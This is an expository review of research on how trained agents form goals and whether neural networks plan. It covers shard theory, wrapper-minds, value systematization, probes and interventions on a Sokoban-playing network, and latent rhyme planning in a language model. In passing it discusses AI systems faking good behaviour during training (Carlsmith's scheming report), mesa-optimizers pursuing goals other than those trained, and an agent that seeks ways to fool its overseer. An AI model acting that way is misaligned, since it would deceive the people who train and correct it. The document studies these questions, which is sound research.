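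Planning is a simpler defence than merging goals. An agent that foresees all three swaps can compare keeping A with ending up with A and 3 less money, and any heuristic that favours keeping money will oppose the first swap. The agent only has to decline a trade in this example, although Ruthenis thinks that it could predict its erratic behaviour but couldn't prevent it without doing worse. The defence is weaker when the offers are far apart in time or the agent can't predict them, but an intention to keep A, of the kind Bratman described, might still protect the agent.

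A more serious problem for the argument is that consistent preferences don't require a single goal. Suppose an agent wants diamonds and ice cream, and always values one diamond as much as three ice creams. Nobody can drain its money with a cycle of trades, although its two goals remain separate. The threat of exploitation therefore gives an agent a reason to fix its exchange rates, but not to have fewer goals. When a critic raised diamonds and ice cream, Ruthenis agreed that these two goals wouldn't merge and said that the agent would settle on an exchange rate between them.

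Ruthenis has other reasons to expect compilation. One is that reasoning through a long list of rules before every action would be slow, though heuristics that act without deliberation are faster still. A better reason is that a broad aim is useful in more unfamiliar situations than a narrow rule. Someone who has learned only the customs of a small community wouldn't know how to behave in an alien society, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences could ask what the aliens prefer. But the benefit depends on having inferred the right aim, because a wrong one will mislead the agent everywhere. Aims such as going home or making people happy also carry over to new places without having to merge.

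### Who controls the search?

A commenter on *Value Formation* found its reasoning about selection pressure "sketchy" and suspected that search itself develops out of heuristics. For example, several heuristics may depend on whether the agent can reach the other side of the room. They would probably share the machinery for computing this, and that machinery could grow into a general search.

Ruthenis allowed in a footnote that search might grow out of heuristics, but this possibility weakens his argument more than he admits. He argues partly that a new search procedure would have no use until training gave it a goal. If search grew out of heuristics, it was useful from the start, and training had less need to add a drive to find one overall purpose. The critic also saw no reason why the heuristics would later lose control.

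Ruthenis replied that he now thought shards would not want to be compiled, and that training imposes the process on them. The heuristics are a good guide to reward only in combination, so an agent that inferred their joint purpose would do better in new situations. He defended a similar view in a later exchange about an agent that steers a boat and likes both winning races and making loops in the water. Only racing earns reward, so training strengthens the agent's habit of using its search to win races, and over time the search is used for little else.

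The other participant answered that a better search procedure helps with any goal, so training can improve the procedure without tying it to a particular one. An agent that knows it needs a faster boat should think about boats, and constantly returning to the race would only distract it. Ruthenis accepted subgoals as long as they served the race. His argument is plausible for an agent rewarded for one kind of success, but it implies many goals for an agent rewarded for many unrelated things.

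Turner's disagreement goes deeper, because he doesn't think agents maximise their values. He describes a person who likes candy as having thousands of small rules, much like those in the baby's juice shard. If she lost one, such as a rule that makes her mouth water when she hears the word "candy", she would still like candy. None of the rules scores every possible future, so Turner thinks she has nothing to maximise, and that her values instead decide what she plans for.

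He also imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Only the second would give him a reason to look for ways to fool her. A boy who cares about the work itself also has a reason to avoid any line of thought that he can foresee would lead him to deceive himself.

This distinction becomes less sharp when an agent compares plans. In Turner's outline of an agent that values diamonds, the agent considers a few changes to its current plan and accepts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. The agent prefers more diamonds to fewer, even though it doesn't search every possible future for the best one. Ruthenis objected that a very capable agent would easily come up with extreme plans, so stopping at the first good one might not make much difference. Turner can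 reply that an agent that thinks about its own planning would avoid plans that only look good because of an error. How much the two views differ in practice therefore depends on how widely the agent searches and how well it recognises its own mistakes.

### The debate over wrapper-minds

If compilation were complete, it would produce an agent whose whole cognition serves one fixed goal that its own thinking can't change. The blogger nostalgebraist calls such an agent a wrapper-mind in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022).

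Nostalgebraist contrasts the wrapper-mind with a child who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of spin glasses at thirty. The child's interests mature along with the rest of her knowledge. A wrapper-mind would keep using adult abilities to pursue an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, even after recognising that the idea was confused. Nostalgebraist thinks such an agent would be a disaster for everyone else, but doubts that anyone has to build one. People aren't wrapper-minds, and neither are most neural networks. AlphaGo is an exception when it uses search, but its network also plays well without it.

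In the comments on the essay, Vladimir Nesov gave the usual reasons for expecting wrapper-minds, without committing to all of them. Consistent decisions seem to require a single goal, and training seems to favour agents that have one. Even an AI without a fixed goal might build a wrapper-mind to use resources more efficiently on its behalf. Turner asked why consistent decisions should require this structure, and what the training pressure was supposed to act on. He said nobody had observed a trained network with one goal active in every context. Pope thought a person who made fully consistent decisions would be acting on a compromise among all her values, not on a narrow version of what she "really" wants.

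The commenter interstice pointed out that an agent could behave like a wrapper-mind without being built like one. A society of humanlike minds might bargain until its decisions looked exactly like the pursuit of one goal, even though none of its members had that goal. Similarly, physicists can describe a ball's flight by applying Newton's laws at each moment or by finding the path that minimises a quantity called action, and both methods give the same answer. But a small error in a wrapper-mind's goal could spoil everything it did, while interstice expected the society to tolerate small errors in the design of its minds.

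This makes consistent choices poor evidence for a single stored goal and makes the term "wrapper-mind" harder to apply. Another commenter asked about an AI that wants to make paperclips but learns from people what a paperclip is. Its instruction never changes, but it might start making larger paperclips if people began clipping thicker stacks of paper.

### Clean and messy goals

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In an agent with the clean kind, one part holds the goal and a separate part holds the world model and the ability to plan, so changing the goal would point the same abilities at something else. Messy goal-directedness comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and nobody can draw a clear line between what the agent wants and what it knows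 or can do.

Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum and places people somewhere in the middle. People can often plan an unfamiliar task and do it reasonably well the first time. But someone who didn't want a cookie may still find herself reaching into the jar as she walks past. General planning ability is therefore separate from having a single goal, and people seem to have a good deal of the first without the second.

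Carlsmith argues that variety in the environment favours explicit planning, while the need to act quickly in familiar conditions favours heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, even if those instincts wouldn't work for trading cryptocurrency. No agent has unlimited time or experience of every environment, so he expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain, to some extent, a messy mix of heuristics and planning.

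Carlsmith's example of a messy mind is Bob, an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm so that he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred, who is just as clever and strong, loves doing the work efficiently for its own sake. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would distract him and make him gentler with the animals. Bob can't direct his abilities at a new task and leave his values out of it. But Carlsmith adds that some people perform well for purely instrumental reasons, such as spies who work for governments they despise.

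*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a single human value isn't located in one part of the brain, one concept or one plan. Someone who sees an old friend again may feel a rush of warmth, but the feeling can fade quickly if nothing draws the two back into their old ways of being together. If friendship consists partly of these shared habits, a person who replaced them with the abstract goal of having friends would lose some of what she valued.

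### Why values might become simpler

Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes a process similar to Ruthenis's last step. An agent systematises its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. A person may start out valuing honesty for its own sake, come to care mainly about welfare, and then lie whenever lying does more good. Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to overlook this possibility, even though bargaining between shards might leave some with almost no power.

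An agent that systematises its values gives up some of what it used to care about, because the simpler value won't cover all of it. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. He suggests that neural networks face both pressures. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, which should preserve old values for a while, but networks also tend towards simple solutions.

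Simplicity doesn't always favour broader goals. An AI might learn to acquire resources in general, and then be trained further in environments where money is the only resource. If wanting money is simpler to represent, the AI may lose the broader goal. Ngo calls this value concretisation. He describes his account as speculative, and he expects AI systems to systematise their values less than people do.

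One commenter, apparently Ruthenis, said he had held a nearly identical view and given it up. If an agent values X, Y and Z, finding a simple W that accounts for all three gives it no reason to start caring about W. Someone who loves two friends might support policies that make everyone richer, but only because they would help those friends. The commenter thought broader values start out as shortcuts for large-scale planning. Like Mill's miser, people come to want them for their own sake because they forget that these values were a means, which an ideal agent wouldn't do.

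Ngo replied that existing values are often too vague to settle hard cases. Someone may believe that it is right to divert a trolley by pulling a lever, that it is wrong to push a person onto the track, and that it makes no moral difference whether one uses a lever or one's hands. She needs some way to resolve this conflict, but other readers pointed out that she could add an exception to one of her rules or go with whichever feeling is stronger at the time, as people constantly do. Vagueness therefore gives an agent a reason to refine its values, but not necessarily to simplify them.

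People's moral judgements also suggest that a capable planner need not systematise. Jonathan Haidt asked twelve groups of people about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. In one story, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73 per cent, tolerated this. Even those who felt disgusted often said the act was permissible because it hurt no one. When Haidt asked working-class adults a few blocks away why such acts were wrong, many were baffled that anyone needed a reason. The other groups could almost certainly plan too. The students had probably learned to judge acts by a single principle, so at least some systematising seems to come from education. Ngo himself notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food.

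### What would favour each side

Compilation should be visible when an old aim stops serving the new one. If the vain man now cares only about status, he should lose interest in expensive cars once they no longer impress anyone. If he still wants them, he has gained the broader aim without losing the old one. If a trained network has a clean goal, researchers should be able to redirect the agent's plans in every context by changing one internal representation. In a messy network, the same change would affect the agent's plans in only some contexts, and might also damage its skills.

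Researchers could test the exploitation argument by training two groups of agents that differ only in whether they meet traders who exploit cyclic preferences. If these preferences disappeared only in the group that met the traders, exploitation would be the likely cause. If they disappeared in both groups as planning improved, a pressure towards simplicity or broader usefulness would be a better explanation. If the agents became consistent but kept many separate goals, that would be evidence for Turner and Pope's view over Ruthenis's.

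The spider example suggests a test of whether compiled goals last. Ruthenis expects people to be especially sensitive to the order of their experiences, because new habits form around each compiled goal and the old ones fade. A network whose weights no longer change would keep its original heuristics, so it could undo a bad combination and start again. If he is right, reordering an agent's experiences should change its final goals more if it is still learning than if its weights are fixed.

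## Can a network trained without a world model learn to plan?

Shard theory and Ruthenis's account of merging goals both assume that training by reward can turn simple rules into planning. Their examples are mostly people, and researchers can't watch this change happen inside a baby's brain. An artificial network is easier to study because researchers can read every number in it, alter some of them and run it again. The most detailed results come from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It learned from reward alone, with no built-in world model or search procedure and no human plans to imitate.

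### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area. The usual training set has 900,000 levels, and the test levels are new, so an agent can't succeed by memorising solutions.

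*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its main version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick. Every layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. At each tick, the layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

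The network has no built-in model of what a push does and no built-in procedure for comparing possible moves. The training rule resembles the policy-gradient rule for the toy agent that grabbed juice, except that the multiplier is the reward the agent collects minus the reward the network had predicted.

After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 per cent of the test levels in the easiest set. I2A, an agent with an explicit world model, solved 84 per cent. But a ResNet, a common design for image recognition, solved 96 per cent, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

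Guez and colleagues tested for planning in the network's behaviour rather than its internals. They argued that a planner should generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and perform better with more computing time. DRC solved considerably more levels when they gave it extra time by repeatedly feeding it the opening position before its first move.

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, trained their own copy of the network. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of extra time starts to shrink after about 16 repeats. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that, with six repeats, the share of medium levels solved rose from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent and the share of hard levels from 42.8 to 49.7 per cent.

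The network also takes extra time on its own, often walking in circles before it moves a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Ten steps of pacing lose 1 point and finishing a level earns 10, so on those figures alone, pacing that long raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than 10 percentage points. Keramati and colleagues' rule for when to plan involves the same trade-off.

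Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the network's internal predictions of its moves changed 60 per cent faster while it paced in these circles than at other times. They also trained a version that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. It replaced some of its pacing with standing still, but spent the same total number of steps waiting. The pacing therefore seems to give the network time to compute. The decision to pace could still be a learned heuristic, since training would reward pacing in difficult-looking levels even if the network never weighed the penalty.

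### Reading and changing the plans

A network might do better with more time without forming plans, because it could have a large set of heuristics and need several ticks to carry information from one side of the board to the other. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for plans in the activations of a DRC network they had trained for 250 million steps.

Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never.

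A powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle itself and make it look as though the network had done so, but these probes had only 160 adjustable numbers and took input from one square at a time. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the board instead of the network's activations, and those did much worse. The network must therefore have computed a good deal about its own future moves.

The probes' predictions, when drawn on the board, form chains of arrows that usually link each box to a target, with occasional gaps. The network builds several of these chains at once, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a chain first followed an obvious but blocked route, and the network then replaced it with a longer one. In others, the network changed which box would go to which target. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as evidence that the network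 evaluates its plans. This is the weakest part of their case because it rests on examples they interpreted by eye.

They then held the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became more accurate during those ticks. So the arrows were getting closer to the eventual solution even though the board hadn't changed.

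To test whether the network acts on the arrows, Bush and colleagues altered them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They flipped and rotated 25 designs of each type to make 200 levels. On the short route, they added the pattern that the probe read as "never", and at the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that led along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with patterns from untrained, random probes.

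| Success rate (per cent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Some random patterns diverted the agent from its route often and others hardly ever, with standard deviations in success rate of more than 30 percentage points. The trained patterns still worked much better on average, and in the third layer the difference was large for boxes too. After an intervention, the arrows on the rest of the board often changed to fit the long route, so the network seems to have formed a new plan around the altered squares.

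In these levels, both routes led to a solution. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar method on ordinary hard levels to try to change the direction in which a box was about to move. This worked 49.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they counted it as a success if the box could be redirected in at least one of the other three directions. Many attempts failed because the new push would have trapped the box.

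The intervention changed only the box's current square. The neighbouring squares still held arrows for the old plan, and these may have cancelled the change, so the result doesn't show that the network recognised a bad plan and refused to carry it out.

### How the network builds a path

A probe can detect a plan without showing how the network forms it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and concluded that 59 of them, which they called path channels, store parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, strong activation on a square means that a box there will go right.

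Some of the network's channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover moves up to fifty steps away. The difference matters when one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down. The network keeps the second move in a long-term channel until the first is over, then transfers it to a short-term one.

Suppose a box sits above and to the left of its target, with open floor in between. It can go down and then right, or right and then down. The network's first weights detect the box and the target and mark a few squares next to each. Small patterns of weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen each path one square at a time. If "down" is active on a square, one kernel activates "down" on the square below. Another works backward from the target and marks the square the box would have to come from.

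Other kernels add turns, but they are weaker, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it. Walls and targets add negative signals that stop the path from continuing through them. The network constructs both routes from the box to the target this way.

The two routes then compete on the square where the box stands. Each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others. Suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5. At each tick, a direction gains half its own value and loses half the other's, with values kept between 0 and 1. The two values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15, and finally 1 and 0. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a slight advantage can settle the choice within a few ticks.

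In the real network, "down" won here by the end of the second time step. Removing the weights that connect the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. Normally, once a route for the box has won, other channels copy it one square behind the box, where the agent must stand to push. They also add the agent's path to that square, and a final group of channels extracts the next move.

A specialised heuristic can influence the plan by adding to or subtracting from these values. In the invented example, a rule that detects a risk of trapping the box might take 0.2 from "down". "Down" would then start at 0.4 and "right" at 0.5, so "right" would win. The rule could do this without any information about the target's location or the rest of the route. The real network seems to have many such influences. For instance, its paths tend to grow toward nearby boxes and targets, and the researchers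 couldn't label 21 of its channels, some of which seem to matter on harder levels.

The network can also abandon a path that leads to a dead end. In a larger level of 20 by 20 squares, the researchers followed a path growing backward from the target. At a fork, the path continued straight because the kernels for going straight are stronger. It reached a wall, turned, and ran into another wall. Strong negative activation then spread from there back along the path, through the same kernels that had built it. As the path faded, the other branch at the fork became active and joined the path coming from the box. The wrong branch was visible in the sixth time step and the correct route by the tenth.

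When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and drew it straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for places where a plan had faded just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that square positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also play a part in the competition between directions.

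To test how much the network depends on its stored plan, the researchers erased what a group of channels had built up over earlier moves, leaving only what the network could compute from one look at the previous position. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

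Four more DRC networks, trained from different random starting weights, each developed short-term and long-term path channels and similar plan extension kernels. Most also had clear competition between directions. The solution therefore doesn't seem to be a fluke of one training run, at least for this design and this game.

### Do these rules amount to search?

A plan extension kernel closely resembles a learned heuristic in that it applies a local rule, "if this square is marked, mark the next one", which doesn't depend on the level as a whole. But an ordinary learned heuristic turns a situation into an action, whereas this rule turns part of a possible future into the next part. The network can apply it many times before the agent moves, producing sequences of actions. Signals from walls eliminate some of these sequences, and the competition selects among the rest.

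This lends some support to the commenter on *Value Formation* who suspected that search develops out of heuristics rather than as a separate procedure. The finished planner does consist of small rules that many paths share. It is less clear whether those rules began as ordinary heuristics for choosing moves, because the researchers analyzed most of the mechanism only after training.

A textbook search program would represent the whole board after each possible move, and four boxes can be arranged on 64 open squares in 635,376 ways. DRC instead plans for each box separately by marking directions on squares. With four directions and 64 squares, it needs only 256 marks to represent all the paths at one range of time. This representation is much smaller, but it makes it harder to predict how moving one box will affect the others.

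Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search. By "search" they meant generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the one with the highest value. They couldn't find a number in the network that represented the value of a whole plan. Extra thinking time also didn't help most in the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions.

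A year later, they argued that the path activations act as values. Only strong paths survive, and the strength of each part depends on the parts around it. This may explain why they had failed to find a single number for a plan's value. They still call the activations only an analogue of a value function. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the 2026 version of the work, describes the kernels as part of a learned transition model, which is a kind of world model.

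The network plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, because it forms sequences of future actions, rejects those that run into walls and acts on the rest. But it evaluates routes crudely. The training reward fell by 0.1 points for every move, so a planner that compared routes by expected reward would prefer the shorter of two workable ones. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer needed three more squares and the shorter still needed two.

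The network had learned to favour whichever route connects first, or most strongly. In normal play each route starts from nothing and grows at the same speed, so the shortest usually connects first and the network appears to favour short routes. This is a small, real case of the problem with the juice and the dispenser's click. Short routes and early, strong connections went together throughout training, and the planner ended up selecting for the connections, which the reward didn't measure.

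The mechanism also weakens over distance, and on boards much larger than those in training, a path fades after 10 to 15 squares. In a hypothetical case where each extension kept 80 per cent of the activation, less than 4 per cent would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the responsible weights by 1.2 would raise those figures to 96 and 54 per cent. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied a set of weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, compared with 15 before. With a factor of 1.4, which would make activation grow at every step in the hypothetical case, the network got stuck in a loop on one very large level and could no longer back out of wrong paths.

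*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of FAR.AI slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, presents DRC as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, possibly a different goal from the one its training rewarded. *Pacing Outside the Box*, an earlier post about the project, cautioned that the network may not behave as a utility maximiser, even though it seems to plan. That caution seems sensible given the experiment with the two routes, because the network keeps no overall score that it could maximise.

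### When the plans appear

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five extra moves to think. The two measures rose together. Extra time helped reliably only once the plan representations were fairly well formed.

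The interventions give independent evidence that the plans control what the agent does. That evidence is needed because many abilities improve during training, so two could improve together without one depending on the other. The timing is also consistent with the agent using plans, because the network can't use extra time to improve a plan it can't represent.

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the competition between directions in their own network. They compared "self", the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves, with "cross", the average weight to the channels for other directions:

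(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The formula's result was about −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 at about 19 million, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. The paper calls this a rapid transition, but the formula exaggerates its speed. It gives +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small both are. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 score the same as the final weights of about 0.5 and −0.2. The network therefore had the right arrangement early, but the competition kept getting stronger long afterwards.

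Neither team describes in similar detail how the network chose its moves before it had plans. Shard theory predicts that it first used simple grabbing rules, such as "push a box that is next to a target", and that later rules built on these. To check this, researchers would have to analyze early copies of the network as thoroughly as the finished one and see whether the kernels that extend paths developed from weights that earlier chose moves directly.

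### Look-ahead in chess and the two-step task

DRC suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has a place for every square, its weights connect neighbouring squares, and a push moves a box to a neighbouring square, so it can easily learn a rule for extending a path. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet playing Sokoban and a DRC network playing a simplified Pac-Man. Both are grid games, so it remains unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

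Chess gives a broader test, at least of looking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, with the program's search switched off, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. In difficult puzzles, its choice depended heavily on activations at the square where the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, should land. Disturbing those activations did much more damage than disturbing those at most other squares. A probe also predicted that second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

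In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz extended this work. He found signs that the network handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varied greatly between positions.

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so learned look-ahead doesn't require DRC's design. But unlike DRC, Leela's network was trained to reproduce the results of a search, as AlphaZero's was, and those results already reflected look-ahead. The chess work therefore shows that a network can learn to do some of a planner's look-ahead in a single pass, but it is weaker evidence that training on reward alone would produce this ability.

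In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used model-free learning to train a recurrent network on the two-step task. The network played many short games in which the odds of winning changed, and its input included its last action and reward. The researchers then froze its weights, so it could adapt to a new game only through changes in its activations. It tended to switch after a win that followed a rare transition, as a model-based learner does. Its prediction errors also reflected model-based values, similar to what Daw and colleagues saw in people's ventral striatum.

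The two-step task is so small that a few learned heuristics can produce the same choices. Suppose the left option usually leads to a blue screen and the right option to a red one. An agent could follow four rules:

- after a win on blue, choose left;
- after a loss on blue, choose right;
- after a win on red, choose right;
- after a loss on red, choose left.

These rules match the model-based column of the earlier table, but an agent that follows them never predicts where a choice will lead. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) warned about such strategies in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* An experimenter could detect them by swapping which option usually leads to which screen. A planner that noticed the swap would change its choices, but an agent following the four rules would keep going to the wrong screen. In Sokoban the walls differ from level to level, so each level already requires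 the agent to adapt to changes in where its moves lead.

### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, approached the question mathematically. They proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, however it was trained. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them fully, and the rules of the environment don't change.
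- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent takes a goal as an input, and goals can have up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Someone who could observe only the agent's choices could then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

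√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method infers a probability the agent has learned from a series of choices between goals. Suppose a lever yields sugar 70 per cent of the time, but only the agent has learned this. An experimenter asks it to press the lever 100 times and to choose between two goals, getting sugar at most k times or getting it more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. The experimenter repeats this with different values of k. A capable agent chooses "more than 50" when k is 50 and "at most 90" when k is 90. It switches at around k = 70, which tells the experimenter that the probability is about 70 per cent.

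For a transition probability of P = 0.7, the error is at most about 0.065 if the agent always does as well as possible and goals can have 101 steps. The limit rises to about 0.09 if the agent has only half the best possible chance of success. With two-step goals, the limit is about 0.65 even for the best possible agent, a nearly useless bound. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the transition probabilities in this way from the choices of agents that pursue only immediate, single-step goals.

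In the theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if its choices determine one, and the agent need not consult that model when it acts. A table listing the right response for every goal would satisfy the theorem without planning. Such a table would soon become impossible to store, since ten possible subgoals in sequences of ten already give ten billion goals. An agent of limited size would have to compute its responses, and a world model is an obvious way to do that, but this argument rests on limited storage and is not part of the proof.

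DRC falls outside the theorem because it doesn't take a goal as an input. It has still learned part of a world model, but for a single purpose, and its plans start from weights that detect target squares. If an experimenter made one target worthless, the network's input wouldn't change, so it would presumably keep planning routes to that target until further training altered its weights. It would then be responding to devaluation like a rat with a habit, even though it can plan fifty moves ahead and find a new route when the walls move. The rat with a successor representation had the opposite problem, since it adjusted at once to spoiled sugar but not to swapped dispensers.

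## Do language models plan ahead or follow learned patterns?

Unlike the Sokoban network, which learned only from reward, a language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. It reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more likely. To write, the model produces one token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

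This training could teach a model many patterns about which words tend to follow which. It could also teach the model to plan, because people often know how their sentences will end, and a model that works out where a sentence is going can predict its words better. Latent planning is planning inside a model's activations, as opposed to a plan the model writes out as text.

### What next-word training rewards

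The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the noun to come is "accountant". Training measures a model's error, or loss, as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. Suppose similar sentences continue with "a" 80 per cent of the time and with "an" 20 per cent. A model that has learned only these frequencies has an average loss of

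−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

A model that already represents "accountant" can bring its loss on this token close to 0, so training rewards looking ahead, but only slightly. Most tokens don't require it, and a small model can gain more by learning common patterns first.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give another reason why planning may be slow to appear. During pretraining, the text supplies "an" even if the model predicted "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan because the model does have to continue from its own mistakes.

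They count a model as planning only if it meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later, not just as the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

A model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is". If that representation causes it to write "Austin" later, it has planned forward. But it could predict "is" without knowing which city comes next, so it probably hasn't planned backward from "Austin" to choose "is".

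Both conditions concern causes, which a probe can't establish. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, probes could predict the animal fairly well before the sentence began. The researchers then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time, so most of the information the probes had detected didn't determine the choice.

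A model could meet both conditions without comparing alternatives, which Bush and colleagues required of their Sokoban agent. It could pick the first suitable word and write toward it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence for latent planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

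To trace the computation, the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million features, which are internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The substitute only approximates the real model, so the researchers then changed these features in the real one.

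When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote different words on the way there. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce "like" through features for comparisons, so the model had planned backward from the last word as well as forward. The researchers also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This made "green" a likely last word, but only when they intervened at the line break.

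The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The model mentioned a meadow to set up "green", even though the line didn't rhyme with "light".

Adding a strong artificial signal shows that the model can write toward a word. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that it was already doing so, because the model produced that signal itself. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

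### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for simpler planning in five models from Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models. The models had from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In one task, the models had to choose "a" or "an" before a noun that the sentence described but didn't name. The correct article was "a" in 353 of the 458 examples. A model that always chose "a" would therefore score 77 per cent, so the informative examples are those that require "an".

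The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose steadily with size among the mid-sized models, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of these cases right.

Another task began with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left" and tested whether the model would continue with "is" or "are". Qwen-3 models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose correctly. Smaller ones often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had done the subtraction but hadn't used the answer in time to choose the verb. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", even the largest models did poorly on "la", perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

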